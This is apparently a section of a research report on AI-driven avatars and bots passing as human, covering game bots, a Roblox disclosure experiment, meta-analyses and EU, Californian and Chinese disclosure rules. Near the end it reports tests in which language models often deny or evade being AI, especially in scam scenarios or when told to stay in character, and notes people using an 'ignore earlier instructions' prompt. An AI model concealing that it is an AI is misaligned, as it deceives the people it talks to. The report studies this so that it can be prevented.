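One argument for bots is that they can help when a game has been out for years and newcomers meet experienced opponents, lose at once and leave. Yang and colleagues found that even skilled players took part more after bots arrived, perhaps because more beginners stayed long enough to become worthwhile opponents. Some people also want bots. One poster on the Epic Games community forum wrote that bot lobbies "are not hurting anyone", and Bensabath, in *How to get a Fortnite Bot Lobby quick and easy*, explains how to enter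 one to practise or finish challenges.

Critics object mainly to games concealing the bots. Wccftech's *PUBG Mobile Uses Bots to Make You Think You’re Better* describes how the newly released phone version filled people's first matches with easy bots and added real players as they advanced. Many newcomers won their first match and had no reason to doubt that they had beaten other people. Their results would probably get worse later, even as their skills improved, because they faced more human opponents.

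Bots also make a game look busier than it is. Blazewicz reports that some PUBG players accused the developers of using them to hide falling interest. According to Eurogamer's *PUBG brings controversial bots to PC servers*, the company acknowledged that bots had become a "controversial topic" but kept them and promised to improve them. PUBG Lookup's *Community analytics in the age of bots* explains that the site estimated the number of players from a sample of matches, and that its estimate suddenly showed a huge drop because each match now contained fewer humans, even though the number of people playing need not have changed.

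Hearn proposed that Epic let players switch bots on or off. This would suit people who want human opponents and people who knowingly want easy practice. It might do less for nervous beginners if Yang is right about why the bots help, because players who had chosen to face bots would know that their wins were probably not against people.

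## What changes when people are told an avatar is AI: a Roblox experiment and the wider evidence

Yang argues that *PUBG*'s bots hold people's interest because nobody knows which opponents are human. If so, labelling the bots should make people play less. An experiment on Roblox, a platform where users build games for one another, tested such a label in a much simpler game. In *Find The Button*, players search a room for a hidden button, click it and go on to the next room. Visser, who co-owns the game, gives the fullest account of the experiment in *AI and Avatars* (2023), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University. *The Impacts of AI Avatar Appearance and Disclosure on User Motivation* (Visser, van der Putten and Zohrehvand, 2024) reports the main results.

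### A companion in Find The Button

For two weeks in 2023, players could enter a special mode with 15 levels and receive a virtual pet and in-game coins for taking part. The software assigned about a third of them to play alone. The rest had a companion, an AI-driven avatar that walked between preset points as if it were searching too. It never spoke or followed the player, and it appeared in the next room a few seconds after the player found the button.

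Half of the players with a companion read on the opening screen that they would play with "a NPC player controlled by the computer". Everyone else saw the screen without that sentence. Each player then chose one of five bodies and rated how feminine or masculine it looked. The companion received one of the same five bodies at random. On average, players rated two of the bodies as feminine and three as masculine.

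The on-screen message told the informed players both that they would have a companion and that it was software. The uninformed players were told neither. Nobody asked any of them who they thought was controlling the avatar, and Visser suspects that its simple movements may have revealed that it was software. If most of the uninformed players already believed this, the message changed few people's beliefs, and we could learn little from its effect about avatars that people would otherwise take for human.

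### How fast people played

Visser and colleagues measured motivation as time spent in the special mode divided by the number of levels completed. They treated fewer seconds per level as more intense play. They predicted that people would play more intensely with a companion than alone, more intensely with a masculine companion than a feminine one, and less intensely when they knew the companion was AI. All three effects were significant in the opposite direction.

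| Comparison | Predicted seconds per level | Observed difference | 95% interval | Size in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companion, compared with playing alone | Fewer | +13.0 | 12.0 to 13.9 | 0.22 |
| Masculine companion, compared with feminine | Fewer | +2.2 | 0.8 to 3.6 | 0.04 |
| Companion disclosed as AI, compared with undisclosed | More | −1.5 | −2.6 to −0.4 | 0.02 |

The effect of disclosure is tiny, less than 2% of the average of about 82 seconds per level. It was statistically significant because each of the two groups had almost 25,000 players. The effect of the companion's apparent gender is also small, but the published figure may understate it. Judging by the counts, this comparison covered all 72,903 players in the analysis, including the 23,079 who played without a companion. Among players who had one, the difference may have been closer to three seconds.

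The largest effect is harder to interpret because the analysis excludes many players. Of the 126,013 people who started, 53,099 left before finishing the first level. Visser and colleagues excluded them because they might not have understood the task, along with 11 players who were suspiciously fast. If the software had assigned exactly a third of the starters to each group, about 55% of those who played alone were included, compared with 59% of those with a companion. Either the assignment was uneven, or the companion kept some people from quitting during the first level. If the companion kept them playing, the groups with a companion contained extra hesitant players, who probably searched slowly. These players could not account for the whole 13-second difference, because they would have had to take almost three minutes longer per level than everyone else. The comparison between disclosed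 and undisclosed companions does not have this problem, because both groups kept nearly the same number of players.

Seconds per level also depends on when people quit, not only on how fast they play. Someone who needs 50 seconds for each room and finishes all 15 scores 50. Someone just as fast who gives up 50 seconds into the second room scores 100, because the total time includes the unfinished room but is divided only by the number of rooms completed. A companion could also raise the score by distracting people who stop to watch it.

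### Who kept playing

The share of players who finished all 15 levels is a more direct measure of persistence, and only 11.6% of those in the analysis did so. Visser writes that having a companion raised the chance of finishing by 3.3 percentage points and that disclosure lowered it by 3.7 points. But these figures appear to be coefficients from a probit model, which have to be converted to percentage points. The conversion gives an increase of about 0.6 points and a decrease of about 0.7 points.

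On the same conversion, roughly 11.2% of people finished when they played alone, 12.2% with an undisclosed companion and 11.5% with a disclosed one. Disclosure removed most of a very small benefit, though its effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points. On this measure, as predicted in the thesis, people were slightly less likely to quit when they had a companion, but disclosure weakened this effect. Players who knew about the AI were a little quicker and a little more likely to leave, as they might be if they paid the companion less attention.

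The 2024 paper leaves out the completion results but seems to include one by accident. It states that people with a disclosed companion took no longer per level than people who played alone, although its other figures put the difference at about 12 seconds. The interval it gives for this comparison, −0.003 to 0.008, makes sense as a difference in the share who finished. For the most intense play, the thesis advises companies not to tell players about the AI, whereas the paper advises telling them. The effects are so small that companies have little reason to do either.

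About half of the game's players were 13 or younger, so adults might respond differently. Most players in the undisclosed group never learned what their companion was. A final screen told those who finished, but Roblox cannot show a message to someone who has closed the game. Nearly 22,000 people who had completed at least one level with the undisclosed companion left without seeing that screen. There is no known replication of the experiment.

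### The average effect of believing in a human

Nobody in the Roblox experiment had a human companion or was told they had one. Laboratory experiments, by contrast, usually tell some participants that a person controls a figure and others that software does. *Avatars versus agents* (Fox and colleagues, 2015) is a meta-analysis of 32 studies. According to the summary in *Do People Matter?* (Wei and Bramwell-Dicks, 2022), it found that figures have more social influence when people believe a human controls them.

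According to Zhang and colleagues, Fox and colleagues found that people's belief about who controlled a figure mattered more in cooperative and competitive tasks than in neutral ones, and more when real people controlled the figures in both conditions. The second finding is hard to reconcile with the threshold model. Under that model, realistic behaviour should make up for the belief that software is in control, so the label should matter least when a person actually controls the figure.

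Felnhofer, Knaust and Weiss led a 2024 meta-analysis of experiments in immersive VR, covering 20 studies and 911 participants. Belief in a human controller raised social presence by 0.65 and evaluations of the figure by 0.30, measured in Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two groups in standard deviations. If one person believes a human is in control and another believes software is, the first would report more social presence about 68% of the time and a better evaluation about 58% of the time. Both percentages would be 50% if belief made no difference.

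Felnhofer and colleagues found no effect of belief on behaviour towards the figure, and conclude that belief alters deliberate responses but not automatic ones. Fox and colleagues found almost the reverse in desktop studies, where belief affected objective measures more than people's own reports. The findings may conflict partly because "behaviour" covers very different things, from where people look to whether they share money.

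Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, criticised Fox and colleagues for combining such different measures into a single result. Their own meta-analysis covers 146 studies and treats 23 kinds of response separately. It includes only two-party interactions in which the software did the task as well as the human. The table shows some of the results. A negative number means people showed less of the response towards software than towards humans.

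| Response | Difference (g) | 95% interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping and sharing | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 |
| Liking the partner | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 | 28 |
| Social presence | −0.28 | −0.52 to −0.05 | 9 |
| Saying that one trusts the partner | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 | 25 |
| Strategic choices in economic games | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.01 | 13 |
| Relying on the partner or taking a risk | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |
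| Adjusting to the partner | 0.00 | −0.10 to 0.09 | 22 |
| Disclosing personal information | +0.03 | −0.16 to 0.21 | 9 |

The separate results help explain why the earlier reviews disagreed. The difference is practically zero for "adjusting to the partner", which includes keeping a certain distance and matching the other's movements, things people mostly do without thinking. It is fairly large for helping and sharing, which are choices. A review of behaviour could therefore find a strong effect or none, depending on which kind its studies had measured. Some bodily reactions do seem to depend on what people believe, however. Wei and Bramwell-Dicks describe a VR experiment by Kothgassner and colleagues (2021) in which other players left the participant out of a ball game. Participants had higher levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and stayed stressed for longer, when they thought people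 had excluded them than when they thought software had.

The results of Zhou and colleagues mix the effect of a label with the effect of appearance, because the software and the human sometimes looked different. People liked the software much less than the human when the two looked different (−0.54), but hardly less when they looked alike (−0.06, not significant). AI-driven and human-driven avatars can use the same bodies in a virtual world, so the second figure is the better guide to a label's effect there.

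People were also more satisfied with software opponents than with human ones (+0.49, from six studies). This is some evidence against the fear that labelling opponents as AI would spoil a game. But Yang's argument about *PUBG* was about pride in winning, which is different from satisfaction with an encounter.

### Experiments in which the label did little

Individual experiments have often found no effect of the label. In *The Influence of Anthropomorphism on Mental Models of Agents and Avatars*, Nowak (2000) told some of 134 students that they would interact with a human and the rest that they would interact with a bot. The partner had a humanlike picture, a much less humanlike one or none. The students perceived the supposed human and the supposed bot alike, but they found the partner less credible, likeable and present with the less humanlike picture than with the humanlike one or no picture.

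In the experiment by von der Pütten and colleagues, the figure's behaviour affected more measures than the label did, but most measures did not change with either. More realistic behaviour did not always make a better impression. People rated the figure that nodded as weaker and more naive, perhaps because it nodded at everything they said.

Telling people that a partner is a human or a computer can change how they behave without changing how they rate the partner. Von der Pütten and colleagues cite an experiment by Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) in which an ordinary computer interviewed people using recorded speech. Participants who believed the interviewer was human smiled more and filled more of the silences, but they rated the interviewer no differently, so a questionnaire alone would have missed the effect.

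Wei and Bramwell-Dicks studied both experience and behaviour in a VR game. Thirty-two students went through a cave maze with two other characters, both controlled by software. The experimenter told half the students the truth. The experimenter told the other half that two more participants were playing from nearby rooms, then left for a few minutes as if to check that they were ready. All 16 in this group said afterwards that they had believed it.

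They reported a stronger sense of presence, averaging 75.6 against 69.9 on a scale from 14 to 84. The questionnaire measured the feeling of being in the virtual place, not of being with another person. Believing they had company apparently made the cave itself more absorbing. According to the experimenter, these students also explored more of it, presumably to find the others.

Late in the game, a character that had run out of health asked for four crystals. Giving them away meant facing the hardest obstacle without protection. Twelve of the 16 students who believed the character was a human player agreed, as did nine of the 16 who knew it was software. The difference was not significant, and Wei and Bramwell-Dicks report no evidence that people help supposed humans more. But the gap between 75% and 56% is sizeable, and detecting it reliably would take about 100 people per group. It equals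 about 0.47 standard deviations, just below the range of 0.48 to 0.82 that Zhou and colleagues found for helping and sharing. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against an effect of the label on helping, and its result fits reasonably well with the studies that found one.

The students' explanations suggest why a label might matter less in a game than elsewhere. Several of those who refused said that it was only a virtual game and that "being evil" had no real consequences. About half of those who refused did so partly out of curiosity about what would happen if the character died. Someone who thinks this way may be as willing to let a human player die as to let a bot die.

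### Confiding in software and cooperating with it

A label saying "AI" can make people more open. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Lucas and colleagues (2014) in which people were more willing to disclose information to the same virtual interviewer when they believed a computer, rather than a person, controlled it. People may not expect a program to think badly of an embarrassing answer, as a person might.

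This benefit does not seem to be general. Von der Pütten and colleagues asked participants which of their characteristics they were proudest of and what had been the biggest disappointment of their lives. Those who thought they were talking to software named no more characteristics than the others, and the disappointments they described were no more intimate. The average effect across the nine studies in Zhou and colleagues' meta-analysis is also close to zero. Lucas and colleagues may have studied a situation in which people particularly feared being judged.

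Zhang and colleagues also cite research in which people felt less heard when they believed a response came from an AI, even though the words were the same. Labeling an avatar as AI could therefore make people more frank about their troubles but less comforted by its replies. An avatar that collects medical histories needs frank answers, but the loss of comfort would matter more for one meant to keep lonely people company.

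The best-known case against labels concerns cooperation. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a human or a bot. In each round, a player gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The researchers told some players the truth about their partner and misled others. Players cooperated more with bots they took for humans than with real humans. When they knew their partner was a bot, they cooperated less and the bots' advantage disappeared. These players did not become more cooperative as the game went on, although the bot kept showing that it was willing to cooperate.

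That last result resembles the UCL interviews, in which people largely kept their early belief about who or what controlled the avatar, even after the controller changed. On Roblox, too, people read the label before they saw the avatar do anything. A label that appeared after an hour of good teamwork might have a different effect, because people would already have seen how the avatar performed as a partner.

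An operator that wants people to cooperate with its avatars thus has a motive to hide that they are AI. The strength of that motive depends on the kind of cooperation. In economic games where each player's result depends on what both do, Zhou and colleagues found an average difference of only −0.09. A player can gain from cooperating in such games whoever the partner is. The gap is much wider for helping and sharing, as in the dictator game, where one player decides how much money to give the other. People seem to withhold mainly generosity from software, which is hard to call a mistake when the software has no use for the money. In a shared world, however, an avatar labelled as AI may be collecting supplies for a team that includes other people, in which case players who refuse to help it also hurt those people.

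### Trust in the avatar, in other people and in the operator

Researchers have often measured trust in the partner. Some ask people how reliable or honest the partner seems, while others watch whether people rely on its advice or take a risk that depends on it. On average, people rely on software about as much as on humans that perform equally well. They report slightly less trust in software on average, but this finding is less certain because results vary a great deal between studies. Behaviour can matter more than identity here too. In *Don't Starve Together*, players trusted the social AI less than human co-players, whatever they thought it was.

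A label on one avatar could also alter how far people trust the others around it. Suppose that a fifth of the avatars in a world are AI-driven. If the operator labels nine in ten of these, only about 2% of the avatars without a label are AI-driven, and people have good reason to believe that an unlabelled stranger is a person. If it labels only half of them, the figure is about 11%. In general, with b for the base rate and L for the share of AI-driven avatars that carry a label, the share of AI among the unlabelled avatars is

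b(1 − L) / (b(1 − L) + 1 − b).

A label could instead remind people that software is present and make them suspicious of anyone who moves stiffly or answers late. None of the label experiments described here measured trust in other people, and most could not have, because they involved only two parties. Yan and colleagues came closest in their group chats, where a contrarian AI teammate made people feel less safe about speaking up. But nobody in those groups saw a label, so the result shows how an AI's behaviour affects a group, not how disclosing the AI does.

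Trust in the operator means believing what the company or researcher says about who is present. The experiments did not measure this either, although many of them depended on telling participants something false. An operator that hides its bots may keep people cooperating until they find out, and a study that ends before then measures the cooperation but not any loss of trust that follows. Researchers could measure that loss by revealing the bots and then asking people whether they believe the operator's next announcement, or by counting how many return.

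The nearest thing to evidence is a remark by Wei and Bramwell-Dicks that none of their participants complained when they learned that the other players were software. Those participants were students who had agreed to be in a study, and the experimenter explained the deception at the end of the session. The *Fortnite* players who learned from leakers that a supposedly bot-free mode contained bots had made no such agreement, and they had chosen the mode because of what Epic had said about it.

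## Disclosure duties and labels for AI-driven avatars

Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has applied to talking AI-driven avatars since 2 August 2026. Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces the wording in force. Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must design them so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The information must be clear and arrive no later than the first interaction.

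The EU postponed one part of Article 50 in July 2026, but not this part. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to put machine-readable marks on the sound, images, video and text that their systems generate. That extension has now ended, so an avatar with a synthetic voice will normally need both a notice that people can perceive and a mark that software can detect.

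The most detailed reading of the article is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which lists avatars in virtual reality among the systems covered. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. The Commission approved the English text in July and left formal adoption until the translations were ready. Its download page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), now describes them as adopted.

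### A talking avatar in a virtual café

Suppose a software company makes Nell, an avatar that runs on a language model and chats by voice with anyone who enters a public café in social VR. The company is the provider, which in the Act means whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it under their own name. If the company offers Nell in the EU, even from a base elsewhere, it has to tell the people Nell talks to that they are talking to an AI. The firm that supplied the language model doesn't have this duty, because Article 50 covers complete systems. A café owner who only hires Nell doesn't have it either, but one who commissioned the avatar and presented it under the café's name would be the provider.

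A business that uses somebody else's AI system is a "deployer" and has other duties. According to the European Commission's question-and-answer page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, deployers must tell people when a system recognises their emotions, and must label deepfakes. A café owner would have to disclose it if Nell read visitors' moods from their voices, or copied a real person's face well enough to fool them.

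The timing is more demanding in a public room because people come and go. On the European Commission's reading, each person must know by their first interaction, so a notice given only to the first visitor does not cover someone who joins ten minutes later. The duty concerns people who interact with the system directly, so a bystander who only overhears Nell talking to somebody else seems to have no right to a notice and may well leave thinking that Nell was a person.

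The company can choose the form of the notice, but the Commission considers several forms insufficient by themselves, including a clause in the terms of use, a mark that only machines can read, the vague word "assistant", and a general statement that a website's services use AI. A sign at the café door reading "Some guests here are AI" would probably be insufficient for the same reason as the general statement, since visitors would not know which guests were AI.

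One prominent notice before the first conversation is enough in most cases. The Commission also expects reminders where people are more likely to be misled or become attached, as with children, AI companions and long conversations in immersive settings. It expects a system to disclose that it is AI whenever someone asks what it is or seems confused about it.

National authorities handle most enforcement, and anyone can complain to them. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two.

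### What counts as obvious

The European Commission limits the exception to cases where an average member of the likely audience would have "almost no doubt" that they were dealing with AI. It adds that people may know such systems exist and still fail to recognise one. In its examples, an NPC in a single-player game needs no notice if no other person could take part and the character's nature is obvious to every player. Realistic avatars or human-sounding voices in virtual reality need a notice because children, older people and people with disabilities in particular may not recognise them as AI.

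The covert tests in group chats and at Worcester support this narrow reading, because many unwarned people failed to recognise the AI. To rely on the exception, a company would need evidence that nearly all ordinary, unwarned visitors recognised its avatar as AI. Listeners did fairly well in the speech tests, but those tests do not provide such evidence because the listeners knew that some of the voices were synthetic.

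An avatar's looks also don't reliably show whether an AI is driving it. The Commission says visible mechanical parts make a physical robot's nature more obvious, but in a social world a person can use a robot avatar and Nell can use a human one.

The law also leaves out some software that people may take for human. Article 50 applies only to AI systems, and the Commission does not count simple rule-based replies as AI. The scripted customers in the Second Life bar might therefore need no notice, although a visitor who takes an avatar for a person makes the same mistake whether a script or a language model runs it.

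It is less clear whether the disclosure duty covers bots in multiplayer matches. The Commission counts an exchange of actions as interaction, so a silent bot that responds to its opponents could be covered if its software qualifies as AI. The guidelines do not discuss this case. If such bots are covered, the operator could not rely on the single-player example, because other people do take part in these matches. Epic's blog posts from 2019 would hardly be enough, since few players will have read them, and PUBG's match records reveal the bots only after the interaction is over.

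Researchers can still run covert tests, because the Act excludes systems put into service solely for scientific research. One of the Commission's examples is a study of whether people can tell AI from humans in spoken conversation. The exclusion is less certain to cover an experiment inside a running commercial game, like the one on Roblox, because the avatar may also serve the game's business.

### California and China

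California has no general duty of this kind. Its bot law, in force since 2019, applies when somebody uses a bot to mislead a person in the state about its artificial identity. LegiList's *AB 410* (2025) says the purpose must be to deceive the person in order to encourage a purchase or sale or influence a vote. The law would let Nell pass as human all evening, but not pose as a fellow customer to sell virtual jackets. Disclosure removes the liability, but according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 410*, it must be clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people the bot deals with.

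The law defines a bot as an online account whose actions are all, or substantially all, automated. An avatar that a person controls half the time would probably fall outside that definition. The California Legislature's *AB410* (2025), a bill to amend the law, stalled in committee in August 2025.

A newer California law, in effect since 1 January 2026, covers "companion chatbots". Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) describes these as AI systems that give adaptive, humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by keeping up a relationship over several conversations. If Nell remembers its regulars and asks about their week, it probably qualifies. The operator must then give a clear notice if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. Olshan's *Looking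 ahead to 2026* (2025) notes that users harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

The EU and California tests could lead to different results for the same avatar. Suppose that 70% of unwarned visitors realise Nell is software. In the EU, the company must inform everyone, because the 30% who don't realise are far more than "almost no doubt" allows. In California, it could argue that a reasonable person would not be misled, since most visitors are not.

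The companion law exempts video-game NPCs and bots that cannot discuss mental health or sexually explicit topics and do not keep up interactions beyond the game, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. A castle guard that talks only about the castle is exempt, but Nell is not, because it will discuss a visitor's divorce. The exemption may not apply to social worlds at all, because the California Legislature's *SB243* defines a video game as "a game" played on an electronic device, and a café offers nothing to win.

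China's rules on labelling AI-generated content, in force since September 2025, require providers of virtual scenes to put a conspicuous notice on the opening screen and allow them to add others while the scene continues. Visitors can learn from the notice that the scene is artificial, but not which of its characters are. Draft rules on humanlike AI services, which China's internet regulator published in December 2025, were closer to Nell's case. They would require providers to remind users that they were interacting with AI and not a person, using pop-ups at first use, at a new login and when a user showed signs of dependence.

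### What happens when people ask

An avatar's answer to "Are you a bot?" matters most when there is no notice or a visitor has missed it. *REALITYTEST* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) examined both what people ask and how language models reply. The researchers, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, first surveyed 503 people in the UK. About 63% remembered being unsure whether they were dealing with a person or an AI, mostly in customer service.

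They then gave 784 people from 49 countries short scenarios, such as a chat with a bank, a possible scam or a match on a dating site. Each scenario ended with a message from the other party, and participants wrote or spoke what they would say next to find out whether that party was human. This produced 3,152 responses in five languages.

| What people did | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | "Are you human or an AI chatbot?" | 30.9% |
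| Asked about the other party's life or role | "Are you married?" | 18.0% |
| Asked for something an AI might be unable to do | "Can we video call?" | 10.7% |
| Tried to exploit a weakness of AI | An order to ignore earlier instructions and supply a recipe | 3.2% |
| Did not openly test the other party | Carrying on, checking the context or leaving | 37.3% |

The researchers had asked everyone to find out, so the last row partly reflects people who misunderstood the task. In ordinary life, the share who ask outright is probably lower, because many people never become suspicious. The scenario affected people's choice of approach much more than their language or background. People asked directly most often in customer service and least often where the other party might be deceiving them. On a dating site, they were more likely to request something like a video call, perhaps because a real person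 might take offence at being asked directly. Visitors to a virtual café may also be reluctant to ask directly.

Gausen and colleagues asked the direct questions of 17 text models and 6 speech models, each playing a role such as a bank's customer service agent or an AI companion. The role instructions did not mention disclosure. Another language model graded the replies and counted only a clear admission of being an AI as disclosure, so an evasive answer scored the same as a claim to be human.

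The text models disclosed that they were AI between 8% and 92% of the time, with Claude Haiku 4.5 the highest, and the speech models between 10% and 57%. Models from the same company could differ greatly, with GPT-5.1 at 86% and GPT-4o at 13%. The wording of the question accounted for more of the variation than the choice of model did (26% versus 18% in text, and 37% versus 10% in speech). Models also disclosed much less often in scenarios built around deception, such as scams, than in customer service, such as banking, even though people being deceived most need an honest answer. Nobody had told the models to hide anything.

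The researchers also tested the three best models of each type with different instructions. With no role, the models disclosed that they were AI 75% to 91% of the time. With a role, they did so 52% to 78% of the time, and adding an instruction to stay in character lowered the rate further. When told never to say that they were AI, they disclosed it only 3% to 27% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from nearly 90% with no role to below 5%. Longer conversations had no consistent effect, since after 20 turns the same model could disclose more often on one subject and less often on another.

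A designer may tell an avatar in a fantasy world to "stay in character" without meaning to deceive anybody. If 31% of suspicious people ask directly and the avatar admits to being an AI 52% to 78% of the time, only about 16% to 24% of suspicious people will get an admission on their first attempt. With an instruction to deny being AI, the figure is 1% to 8%. These are rough lower estimates, because some people would ask again and some indirect questions would also lead to an admission.

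An avatar's denial that it is AI-driven is weak evidence if AI-driven avatars rarely admit what they are. Suppose that a fifth of the avatars in a world are AI-driven and that every human truthfully denies being one. If the AI-driven avatars admit what they are 78% of the time, about 5% of the avatars that do not admit to being AI-driven are. If they admit it only 3% of the time, the share is about 19%, close to the original 20%, so the visitor has learned almost nothing by asking.

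Nell's makers could use a separate program, instead of the language model, to look for questions about identity and reply with a fixed sentence. Gausen and colleagues cite work by Gros and colleagues, who collected more than 2,500 ways of asking "Are you a robot?" and trained classifiers to detect them. The program would still miss some questions, particularly indirect ones or ones spoken over other people's voices. But a fixed reply would not depend on the role the avatar was playing.

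### A notice at the door or a mark on the avatar

A notice at entry is easy to add, reaches people before anyone has spoken to them, and doesn't interrupt the scene afterwards. But many people will click past it, and those who read it may remember only that some avatar in the room is run by AI. The notice can also make visitors suspicious of real people, as the students playing *Don't Starve Together* were of each other. It works better where it could refer to only one avatar, as with the companion on Roblox.

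A permanent mark on the avatar, such as "AI" beside its name, also identifies it to latecomers and bystanders. Where names already float above people's heads, two more letters barely disrupt the scene, though they would be more intrusive in a historical drama that hides all names. A blind visitor, or one who hears Nell from behind, will miss a visual mark. The avatar therefore also needs to say that it is an AI, and the European Commission does not accept a distinctive tone as a substitute. People may also stop noticing a mark they see everywhere.

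The more serious weakness is that visitors may take every unmarked avatar for a person. A platform can mark the AI-driven avatars it supplies, but it may not know about those that others run through ordinary accounts, as makers of language-model characters do in Second Life. If the platform relies on makers to declare their avatars, those of dishonest makers will go unmarked and look more trustworthy as a result.

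Operators could try to detect undeclared avatars automatically, but they would mislabel some humans as AI, as the *Tactical Troops* network did. A false "AI" label could isolate someone in a social world. Such errors would most affect people who move or speak unusually, such as a person with a speech impairment who uses a synthetic voice or a traveller who relies on automatic translation. The Commission places translation and transcription tools outside the duty to inform, which suggests that a label should also depend on who is taking part in the conversation, not on whether software produces the sound.

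### When control changes

A label given at the start can become false if the avatar's controller changes. In the UCL interviews, people mostly kept their first belief about who controlled the avatar after an unannounced switch, so companies cannot expect visitors to notice the change. If a person has been playing Nell and hands over to software, visitors first interact with the AI at that moment, and Article 50 seems to require a notice by then. The European Commission also recommends spoken reminders when an AI system's role changes during a conversation. It does not let companies avoid disclosure merely because a human could step in. If a service mixes human and AI replies, the company must disclose the AI ones, unless a person has properly reviewed and sent them.

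Article 50 does not require a notice when a person takes over from software, but visitors have reason to want one. Someone may have told Nell about a painful divorce because they thought no human was listening. Bozkir and Kasneci (2025), in *Exploring User Acceptance and Concerns toward LLM-powered Conversational Agents in Immersive Extended Reality*, cite research in which people were more uncomfortable about humans receiving data from their headsets than about computers doing so. A company that announces only the switch to AI would not address this concern.

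Announcing a change of control interrupts the interaction, and in some uses it would defeat the purpose. A trainer who takes over a suspect in a police exercise does not want the trainee to start treating the suspect differently. The trainee could instead agree beforehand that control may change and learn afterwards when it did. Frequent switches are awkward to announce in any setting. If a person chooses Nell's words while software handles its face and gestures, a notice for every change would be useless, and a lasting label such as "person with AI assistance" would be more accurate.

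### Proof that a user is human

A platform could label verified humans instead of AI-driven avatars. Users might provide proof of personhood, as this is known, by showing an identity document, taking a biometric scan or presenting a credential from a trusted body that confirms a person is behind the account without naming them. Bot makers could no longer pass a bot off as human just by not declaring it, because an unverified avatar would lack the label.

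However, a credential does not show who is controlling an avatar at a given moment. A verified person can start a program and walk away, or sell the account. The platform has checked the account's owner but not the actual controller, in the sense used for the VR experiments. Visitors who see a "verified human" mark may be less cautious even when the verified person is no longer in control. Repeated checks would reduce this risk, but each one interrupts the visit and may collect more data.

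Privacy is a particular problem in VR because a headset already records a lot about its wearer. Bozkir and Kasneci surveyed 1,036 people living in Germany about talking to AI agents through headsets. People generally accepted the technology but had concerns about privacy, security and trust. They were most worried about location data and least worried about body temperature and the state of virtual objects. Their concerns did not differ measurably between speech processed on the headset, on the user's own server or in a company's cloud. The survey did not ask about identity checks, but it gives platforms little reason to expect that promising to keep a face scan on the device would reassure people.

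Some people would also be unable or unwilling to pass the check, including people without documents, people whose faces or eyes a scanner reads badly, and people who use a virtual world to explore an identity they cannot safely show elsewhere. Even if the check is voluntary, others may come to treat anyone without the mark as a bot.

Giving credentials to AI agents instead of people would require less of human visitors. The Commission suggests that AI agents could carry electronic attestations, stored in the EU's digital identity wallets, that confirm what they are and on whose behalf they act. A platform could read Nell's attestation at login and put the "AI" mark on the avatar, without scanning anybody's face. Labels would then be harder to forge and easier to keep up to date, but a maker who wanted an avatar to pass as human would log it in without an attestation.
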